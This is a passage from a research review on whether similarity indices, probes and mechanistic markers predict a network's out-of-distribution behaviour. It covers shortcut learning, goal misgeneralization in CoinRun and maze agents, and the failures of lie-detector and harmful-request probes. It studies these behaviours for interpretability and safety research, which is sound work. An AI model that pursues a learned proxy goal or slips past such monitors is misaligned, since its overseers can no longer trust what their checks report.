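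Such a shift does not change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this with a CIFAR-10 classifier by moving a whole class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA similarity soon fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but the image had to move much farther.

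Davari and colleagues also trained a network to keep its outputs while its CKA scores took on a chosen pattern. Researchers often compare architectures using the grid of CKA scores between every pair of layers. They made this grid resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, among other things. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before this training and between 85.3% and 85.7% afterwards.

Davari and colleagues made these changes deliberately, and they say that some of them need not occur in many applications. They are most concerned about models whose training nobody controlled, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. They measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the altered networks might still behave differently OOD. But the results show that low CKA similarity is weak evidence that two networks behave differently.

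A high similarity score can also mislead. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA similarity between the early layers of a normally trained network and those of an untrained one. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) traces this problem to the inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so the same pairs of photographs tend to be similar in both networks being compared, which raises the score.

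Their remedy is to remove the part of the agreement that comes from the pixels. Let $K$ hold the similarity of every pair of inputs according to a model's activations, and $K^0$ the similarity of the same pairs according to the raw inputs. They fit $K$ as a multiple of $K^0$ and keep the remainder:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

The corrected similarity is the CKA between the two models' remainders. In a small demonstration with 20 images, the first layers of two random networks had an uncorrected CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. After the correction, the related pair scored higher, as one would expect, with 0.72 against 0.43 for the random pair.

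The correction barely helped to predict OOD accuracy. Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18 networks with different seeds and repeated Ding and colleagues' procedure on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, again using the network with the best OOD accuracy as the reference. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145, or from 54.9% to 55.1% in pairwise accuracy.

### Would a better index help?

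*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of similarity indices, evaluating 24 of them with six tests on image, language and graph models. One test, which needs no reference model, compares all 45 pairs of ten models that differ only in random seed. It checks whether pairs with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

Similarity indices often don't predict which model will fail. For BERT models that classify film reviews, the correlation between the index and the size of the accuracy gap was −0.06 for CKA, −0.14 for Procrustes and −0.33 for PWCCA. For ResNet-18 image classifiers, the correlations were 0.36, 0.21 and −0.02. These figures are rough because each comes from only ten models, but none of the 24 indices did well across all the tests and types of model. Even a strong correlation would predict only the size of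 the accuracy gap, not which model is more accurate.

Indices that combine several layers may do better. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) turns each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk between them. It multiplies these matrices across layers, which gives more weight to links found in several layers, and compares the products for the two networks. The correlation rose from 0.23 with ordinary CKA to 0.41 on the antonym test of Ding and colleagues, and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the numerical test.

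This is a clear improvement on a test where earlier indices had done badly, but the reference model is still the one with the best OOD accuracy. Users of the new index also have to choose which layers to combine. In the *ReSi* tests on language models, layers spread across the network best predicted differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers best predicted differences in individual answers. For ResNet-18, however, the new index's correlation with accuracy differences was 0.17, lower than ordinary CKA's 0.36.

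The choice of index may matter less than the settings used with it. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compared 27 representations with a fixed reference, using CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' tables of distances between inputs. The three indices gave similar rankings, but changing one setting within an index, such as the distance RSA uses or the number of dimensions kept before applying Procrustes, could reverse a result.

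*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) measured the similarity of two models' representations on ImageNet with indices that, like CKA, compare the whole set of activations. Similarity was higher on images that the models classified differently than on images where they agreed, which is puzzling because one would expect the reverse.

### Sorting models without a reference

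An index can still help sort models into groups. In another *ReSi* test, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models to rely on a shortcut to different degrees, by adding an artificial cue to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They checked whether models from the same group had more similar representations than models from different groups. CKA and Procrustes separated the ResNet-18 groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but scored only 0.38 and 0.43 for BERT.

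If a similarity index separated models perfectly, it could sort cow classifiers into those that rely on grass and those that rely on shape, but it wouldn't show which group was which. A developer could then test one model from each group on a few photos of cows on beaches instead of testing every model. But the sorting itself may require OOD data. Klabunde and colleagues compared representations on images where the artificial cue was random, which were already OOD for models trained with a reliable cue. If grass and cows always appear together in the comparison images, the two groups may be harder to tell apart.

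Comparing a model with itself also avoids the need for a reference. Banerjee and colleagues did this with PACS, a set of images showing seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained 48 models, each on three of the styles, and measured how similar each model's internals were across those three. A model whose internals are similar for painted and photographed dogs might also recognize a sketched one.

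Each model gets its own score, so the scores can rank candidates without OOD labels, as long as the training data contain several known styles. The score's Spearman correlation with accuracy on the missing style was 0.58 for CKA, 0.23 for a variant of CCA and 0.14 for RSA. CKA's correlation was much higher when the missing style was photographs (0.81) than when it was sketches (0.45). The paper describes the indices' inputs as activations in one place and as numerical summaries of circuits in another, so it isn't entirely clear what the indices compared.

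Accuracy on held-out images from the training styles had a higher correlation (0.73) than any of the three indices. The 48 models differed in architecture, training method and ID score, so part of CKA's 0.58 may come from differences in quality that ordinary validation would reveal.

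## Can probes show which cue or goal a model has learned?

A successful probe doesn't show that a model will generalize well, because probes often find the intended cue even in models that follow a shortcut. Probes still seem better suited than similarity indices to finding out which rule a model has learned, because they test for a particular cue. A similarity index can show that two cow classifiers differ, but not that one of them relies on grass.

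### Presence, extractability and use

Information about a cue is present in a representation if a probe can recover it. The information is easy to extract if a probe can learn to recover it from a few examples. The model uses the cue if its answers depend on that information.

High probe accuracy is evidence that a model contains a feature, but only if the probe is checked against a control. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a finding by Hewitt and Liang that probes can also score well on random control tasks, so some of a probe's accuracy may come from its own ability to memorize. The standard test of whether the model uses the feature, according to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), is to alter the feature inside the model and see whether the model's predictions change.

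Extractability lies between presence and use. To measure it, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if they already have the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any help, at one bit per label if there are two classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label that the probe considers likely costs few bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total is the description length:

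$$\mathrm{MDL} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the number of blocks, and $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$. A probe trained on those labels uses the activations $h_j$ to assign probability $p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$ to the correct label $y_j$.

Suppose 1,000 photographs are divided into blocks that end at the 100th, 500th and 1,000th. A probe for grass gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, so each later label takes about 0.15 bits to encode and the total is about 237 bits. A probe for shape still performs at chance after 100 examples but does equally well after 500, so its total is about 576 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but grass is easier to extract.

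### Which cue will fine-tuning select?

Earlier researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Yet most of the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT relied on a shortcut, lexical overlap, instead. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a fine-tuned model follows a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to extract than the intended cue. The paper compares the two by dividing the shortcut's description length by the intended cue's, so a ratio above 1 means the intended cue is easier to extract.

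The first test used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended cue was that the first and last numbers matched, that cue's description length was about 1,000 times the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

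The main experiment used generated English sentences, which models had to label as grammatical or not. The intended cue was a rule of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a superficial property, such as sentence length. For each of 20 pairs of cues, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with different shares of counterexamples to the shortcut, from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which a model became almost perfect.

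The easier the intended cue was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to learn the intended rule. The Spearman correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For pairs in which the intended cue was relatively easy to extract, models learned the rule without counterexamples. The fine-tuning data for these pairs fitted both rules equally well, so the task was underspecified, but a measurement taken before fine-tuning indicated which rule the models would learn.

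However, the experiment compared pairs of cues within one model rather than comparing two models. The 100 copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights, so they would all get the same ratio, even though their results on HANS were very different. The method might help a developer choose which pretrained model to fine-tune, but not which of several fine-tuned copies to deploy.

Computing the ratio also requires out-of-distribution examples that contain the shortcut without the intended cue, so a developer must already suspect a particular shortcut. Lovering and colleagues updated the whole network while measuring description length, so their procedure is closer to a trial run of fine-tuning than to an inspection of fixed activations. They also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model's choice.

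The pattern seems to extend to other training methods and shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports it for GPT-2 models trained with reinforcement learning. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which how easily gender could be extracted from language models predicted how much gender bias they showed when classifying biographies.

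The relationship can reverse when researchers measure extractability after training. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used description length to measure how easily shortcuts such as lexical overlap could be extracted from models trained to rely on them less. This training made the shortcuts easier to extract. A developer who rejects whichever of two finished models has the more extractable shortcut could therefore reject the better one.

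### The intended cue in models that fail

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson looked for the intended cue in image classifiers that rely on a shortcut. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually matches the bird. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that a network classifies least accurately. For the last column, they replaced every background with plain grey.

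| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

All three networks can recognize the birds with almost the same accuracy when the background is removed. A test of whether they have learned the intended cue would therefore give them about the same score, although their worst-group accuracy differs by more than 50 points.

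These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may have come from there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks trained from scratch. Each training image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear probe on their last convolutional layer could still distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy.

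They then repaired the failing networks by replacing the last layer with one trained on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard version of Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It rose less on two language datasets, from 65.9% to 74.7% on one drawn from MNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by up to five points, because the shortcut helps on familiar data.

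Sometimes a probe cannot recover the intended cue because the model has not learned it. The probe did poorly when the digit always matched the label and the bottom half of the image showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognize than a digit. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) retrained the last layer on a similar dataset and raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, still well below the 88% of a baseline network. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the same method to medical images, where it improved results for the worst group but did not remove all reliance on shortcuts. A probe that fails to find the intended cue, even with balanced training data, may therefore be more informative than one that succeeds.

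### How a model can contain a cue and ignore it

The results of Lovering and Kirichenko are compatible, because training can make a model rely more on the cue that is easier to extract without erasing the other. Suppose a cow classifier's last layer receives two numbers for each photograph. The grass number is 3 if there is grass and −3 if not, and the shape number is 1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and no other animal does.

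If the last layer's weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent changes the grass weight three times as much as the shape weight. With final weights of 3 and 1, a cow on grass scores $9 + 1 = 10$ and a cow on a beach scores $-9 + 1 = -8$, so the classifier misses the cow on the beach. But the shape number is correct in every photograph, and a probe could read it perfectly. Retraining the layer on photographs in which grass is unrelated to the label would shift the weight from grass to shape.

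A second classifier might compute the same two numbers but give them weights of 0 and 10. It also scores 10 for a cow on grass, and it recognizes the cow on the beach. Any probe would get identical results on the two classifiers, since their activations are the same. They differ in their last-layer weights, which a developer can inspect but may not be able to interpret. To find out which direction in a real network represents shape, the developer needs photographs with only one of the two cues. Each training photograph has either both cues or neither, so a probe trained on them to detect shape may detect grass instead.

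### Recent tests on language models

In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), Mishra, Sharma and Kumar tested whether a probe can predict a model's reliance on irrelevant details. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, changing only a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They call a model sensitive to a problem if changing the detail can cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 50% of the 140 problems in the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B to 23%.

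A linear probe on Qwen's activations, read before Qwen began to answer, predicted which problems the model would be sensitive to with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only Qwen's uncertainty about its next word reached 0.727, a difference too small to favour either method. Another probe reached 0.820 on 15 new problems, but only 0.67 to 0.69 among problems with the same type of irrelevant detail, so part of its higher score came from distinguishing the types.

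The probe ranks problems for one model, so Mishra and colleagues had to run both models on the altered problems to learn that Qwen is more sensitive than Llama. Averaging the probe's predictions might also show which model is more sensitive, but Mishra and colleagues did not test this. Each model would need its own probe, trained on labels from the same kind of behavioural test.

Language models can also contain information that their answers don't reveal. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified which capabilities a user's request called for in 94% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 3 8B. The models' own answers to the same question were right 68% and 60% of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and 62%. This was still well above the 39% accuracy of a classifier that only counted words, but the drop suggests that the probes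 partly relied on wording too.

A probe can learn a shortcut from its own training examples, just as the model can. *False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes that probes for harmful requests mostly detect surface patterns and therefore do badly on new datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that some earlier probes for truthfulness partly tracked whether the model was complying with its instructions. A probe trained on examples where truth and compliance conflict kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all three models tested.

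This makes it hard to use a probe's failure as evidence about the model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes that detect high-stakes conversations had AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on familiar data, and each lost 0.20 to 0.28 on a new dataset. One type of probe reached 0.755 there, while other researchers had got about 0.96 with the same type on a larger model. The larger model may represent the concept better, or the other probe may have had better training.

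### An agent that runs past the coin

For agents, the corresponding question is which goal they have learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, to train agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agents earned reward only for touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

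When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore the coin much less often.

The network had two outputs, an actor that chose the next move and a critic that estimated future reward. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

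The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood next to the end wall, which suggests that the agent had learned to seek the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the actor shared that goal, the agent would stop at the wall or turn back, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to seek the coin. Inferring a goal from one part of a network can therefore be misleading about the goal of the part that chooses the actions.

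### Does the agent represent the coin?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether such an agent's internal state could be used to detect that something was wrong. A CoinRun agent played 1,000 levels with moved coins and handed control to an expert whenever an alarm went off. Five of the alarms responded to uncertainty in the agent's choice of move. Another used an anomaly detector trained on familiar levels to look for unusual activations in the layer just before the output.

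The alarms based on uncertainty went off mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. They improved the agent's results, but less than asking for help at random moments did. The activation alarm did about as well as asking at random, and it went off throughout the level with no apparent connection to the coin.

To test how much better an alarm could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the levels with moved coins to decide when to call the expert. The controller that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

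This evidence is indirect. Many coins lay on ledges, so asking near ledges worked well whether or not the activations contained information about the coin. The controller also may not have used information that was present, just as the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues did not. Training a probe to detect the coin would be a more direct test. Trinh and colleagues used only one late layer, and an earlier layer could represent the coin even if that one does not.

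Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined another CoinRun agent and found a feature in the third of its five convolutional layers that responds to coins and raises the critic's value estimate. Yet this agent also runs past the coin when the coin is moved from its usual place. Someone who inspected the agent only on familiar levels could easily have concluded that it was looking for coins.

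*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with cheese always near the top right corner. Several of the agent's internal channels track the cheese wherever it is, but the agent often goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. As with image classifiers, finding that an agent represents the intended goal does not show that the agent pursues it.

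### Varied levels and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues also proposed that features become interpretable only when the training levels are varied enough. An agent that has seen only a few levels can memorize them instead of learning a general coin detector. To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense, for example by responding consistently to one kind of object. The table gives averages over both agents and both researchers.

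| Training levels | Familiar levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed nearly every level they had trained on, but those with more interpretable features generally did better on unseen levels. Hilton and colleagues still call their hypothesis highly unproven. The interpretability ratings were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a rating of 52.5% and the other gave 8.75%.

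Ranking these agents by number of training levels would also work at least as well as ranking them by the ratings. A fairer test compares the two agents trained on the same number of levels. The agent whose features the two researchers rated as more interpretable on average did better on unseen levels in only three of the seven pairs, which is no better than guessing. Most of the differences within pairs were small, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that interpretability predicts which of two agents with the same training will generalize better.

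The unseen levels also came from the same generator and had the coin in its usual place, so they did not test which goal an agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues also trained on 100,000 levels, and their agent still ran past the coin. Varying the layouts did not help because the coin's position never varied.

### Agents that differ only in their seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with over 1,000 agents.

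In one test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which also determined their training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though a few had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The researchers explain this by how screens encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will also go to a green line, which can look like a preference for shape.

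On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour channel therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found several whose behaviour was unique. For example, only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Such rare cases would be hard to find with an imperfect marker. A marker that always caught the outlier but had a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 26 ordinary agents.

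Training history can predict some of these preferences without inspecting the network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to seek one or two coloured shapes in turn and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They predicted the agents' choices well with a simple model of how each stage of training changes the value of each colour and shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour in their mazes, unlike in the maze of Langosco and colleagues. But Brown and Young's method gives the same forecast for any two agents with the same training history, so distinguishing agents that differ only in seed would require measuring the agents themselves.

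Very few studies have tried this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared their agents only by behaviour. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the internals of five CoinRun agents, but each used a different training method. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues decoded a rough map of a grid, including the goal's location, from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. They also found that the model sometimes picked up a useless key, but they studied only one model. The seven pairs of agents in the CoinRun study by Hilton and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison, though they were not designed as one.

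If Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is right, an agent's first-layer weights for the red and green channels might predict whether it will prefer the green line, even before it has seen one. Testing this directly would take fairly little compute, since each of their agents trains in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

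## Can a model's internal mechanism reveal which rule it will follow?

A small model's internal mechanism can sometimes reveal which rule it will follow. In an experiment with brackets, the internal patterns of small networks on familiar strings helped predict which of two rules each network would follow on unfamiliar ones. Of all the experiments on markers, this one comes closest to comparing models that differ only by chance. The results also raise the question of whether a marker must be part of the mechanism that produces a model's answers or can be just a side effect of it.

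### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well because they gave the same label to every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. For example, `()(())` is true under both rules and `(()()` is false under both.

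The rules disagree on `())(`, which has two brackets of each type but closes one before opening it. Define the depth at position $j$ as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule requires only that the final depth be zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never be negative, so it rejects this string at the third bracket.

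The OOD test consisted of 1,000 strings of this kind. Both rules fit the training data, but a model that counts will label all these strings true, while one that checks nesting will label them all false. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share labelled false, so 100% means a model follows the nesting rule and 0% means it follows the counting rule.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their OOD accuracy covered the whole range. Sixty-six models, the pure counters, labelled every OOD string true. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings false, including three that labelled all of them false. The number of layers strongly affected the outcome, since 61 of the 66 pure counters had only one. In some cases, changing only the random initial weights or only the random order of the training data shifted OOD accuracy by more than 90 points.

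Twelve one-layer models followed a third rule on the OOD strings, labelling a string true if its first bracket was an opening one. They did not follow this rule on familiar strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the false examples, so their behaviour on those strings did not reveal it.

### Heads that track depth

Transformers move information between positions in a string through components called attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of the information there. These models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights that each head assigns from that marker.

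Write $a(j)$ for the weight on bracket $j$ and $d(j)$ for its depth. A head tracks depth on a string if there is a threshold $t$ such that

$$a(j) \ge t \ \text{ exactly when } \ d(j) < 0$$

or such that the same holds with $d(j) \ge 0$. For example, a head that gives the four brackets of `())(` weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 tracks depth, because a threshold of 0.5 picks out the one bracket with negative depth. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths. Familiar data include many such strings, such as `())((`, which is false under both rules. A developer can therefore find hierarchical heads without any OOD data.

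A model that only counts doesn't need to track where the depth was negative, so a model whose heads mark those positions is probably checking nesting. As predicted, models with at least one hierarchical head on familiar data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on OOD strings.

Across all 270 models, part of this success would come from the number of layers. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule, so a developer could have predicted their behaviour from their architecture. Li and colleagues therefore also compared models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. Each group had 30 models, which differed in random seed and in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on OOD accuracy. In every group of two- or three-layer models with OOD accuracies both above and below 50%, the median accuracy of models without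 a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile for models with one.

Li and colleagues do not report pairwise accuracy, but this gap allows a rough estimate. If OOD accuracy had a bell-shaped distribution of the same width for both kinds of model, the model with the head would be closer to the nesting rule in at least 68% of mixed pairs. The real distributions are less regular, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The marker cannot rank two models that both have such a head or both lack one. Among the groups of models with the same depth and weight decay, Li and colleagues report a statistically significant difference for one, the three-layer models with a weight decay of 0.001.

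This is still better evidence than most markers have. The models' in-distribution scores are nearly equal, measuring the marker requires only in-distribution data, and hyperparameters cannot explain the result. There was also a reason to expect a positive correlation, whereas for a marker like class selectivity, whether higher or lower values were better depended on the kind of shift. Li and colleagues' main advantage over someone in a practical setting was that they designed the task, so they knew both candidate rules and could look for a pattern that would distinguish them.

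### Useful heads that do not help

The individual heads were less predictable than the models. About 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were not hierarchical on OOD strings. Most models with a hierarchical head also had a sign-matching head, which gives more weight to negative depths if the string ends at a negative depth and to non-negative depths otherwise. The OOD strings all end at zero, so these heads should have given more weight to non-negative depths, but 25% of them gave more weight to negative ones. A description of what a head does on familiar data may therefore be wrong on OOD data, even when it helps to correctly predict the whole model's behaviour.

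To test whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues flattened the attention so that every head weighted all earlier positions equally. In principle, a model can still check nesting with equal weights. If a head counts an opening bracket as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, its average over the string so far is negative exactly when the depth is negative. A second layer can then check whether the depth was ever negative. Flattening the attention would not hurt a model that already works this way.

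Flattening the attention of heads that consistently favoured negative depths on OOD strings made models follow the nesting rule less often, while flattening sign-matching heads made models follow it more often. The presence of either type of head predicted about equally well that a model would follow the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads seem to have interfered with following it. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

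However, this contrast appears only when the heads are classified by their behaviour on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening tended to reduce OOD accuracy for both types. A developer with only familiar data could use the heads to predict the rule but could not tell which heads interfered with that rule.

Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 points on average but changed OOD accuracy substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but fail on unusual ones. If they had tested only familiar strings, they might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered and discarded their best marker.

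### The case for prediction without explanation

Li and colleagues conclude that a marker doesn't need to cause the behaviour it predicts. They liken their method to twin studies, which compare identical and fraternal twins to study heredity without altering genes. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes, so an intervention is sometimes less informative than a good correlation. The same may be true of disabling part of a network. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that a theory should be judged by its predictions, whether or not the things it describes are real. They think the hierarchical heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, but would still indicate that a model has learned it.

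However, a by-product is informative only as long as the same training process produces both it and the rule. A new architecture, optimizer or dataset could produce one without the other. To find out, a developer would need to train another set of models and measure their OOD behaviour, which is the work a marker is supposed to save. A pattern that carries out the rule should be a more reliable indicator, because the model cannot follow the rule in that way without it. Li and colleagues also caution that their models are very small and that single heads may matter less in large ones.

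An earlier analysis of the fine-tuned copies of BERT relied even less on explanation. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), Juneja and colleagues took two fine-tuned models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and tested the models that lie on a straight line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the loss on ordinary test data stays low from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$, the models lie in the same basin of the loss landscape. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. Language models fine-tuned on the same task fell into groups, with low loss between members of a group and barriers between groups. For natural language inference, models in one group behaved as if they ignored word order, while models in another used rules of thumb based on sentence structure.

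Without any OOD data, this method can sort models that differ only in their random seed into groups. Like a similarity index, though, it does not indicate which group generalizes better, so a developer would still have to test a member of each on sentences like those in HANS. The models must also have the same architecture. Models trained from different starting weights can have a barrier between them just because their neurons are in a different order, so the method is best suited to copies of one pretrained model.

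### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the best internal features for predicting a model's mistakes were the ones the model used to produce its answers. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Li and colleagues. Probes had already shown that a model can contain information it doesn't use, so it makes sense that features in use would be more informative.

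They began with tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out at least part of the algorithm that a language model follows. In one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts, which requires comparing the price with each bound. The result of such a comparison is a causal variable, an intermediate value on which the answer depends. To find where the model stores it, Huang and colleagues searched for a set of directions $Q$ in the activations that they could transplant from one question to another. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ are the activations for the two questions, the transplant produces

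$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{src}}$$

The first term keeps everything about the base question except the causal variable, and the second adds that variable's value from the source question. If $Q$ is right, the model's answer to the base question should change as the algorithm predicts.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses these transplants to check a new answer. Suppose the model says yes to a price question in an unfamiliar format. Researchers transplant its causal variable into ten familiar questions that the model answers correctly, chosen so that the algorithm predicts a yes after each transplant. If the model says yes to nine of the ten, the score is 0.9, and the model probably computed the comparison properly. If it says yes to only five, it may have reached its original answer another way, and that answer is more likely to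 be wrong.

The second method, value probing, avoids these extra runs. Researchers train a linear classifier on familiar questions to read the value of the causal variable from the model's activations, for example whether the price is above the lower bound. On a new question, they use the classifier's confidence as the score. Low confidence means the activations lie between the regions for the possible values, or far from all of them.

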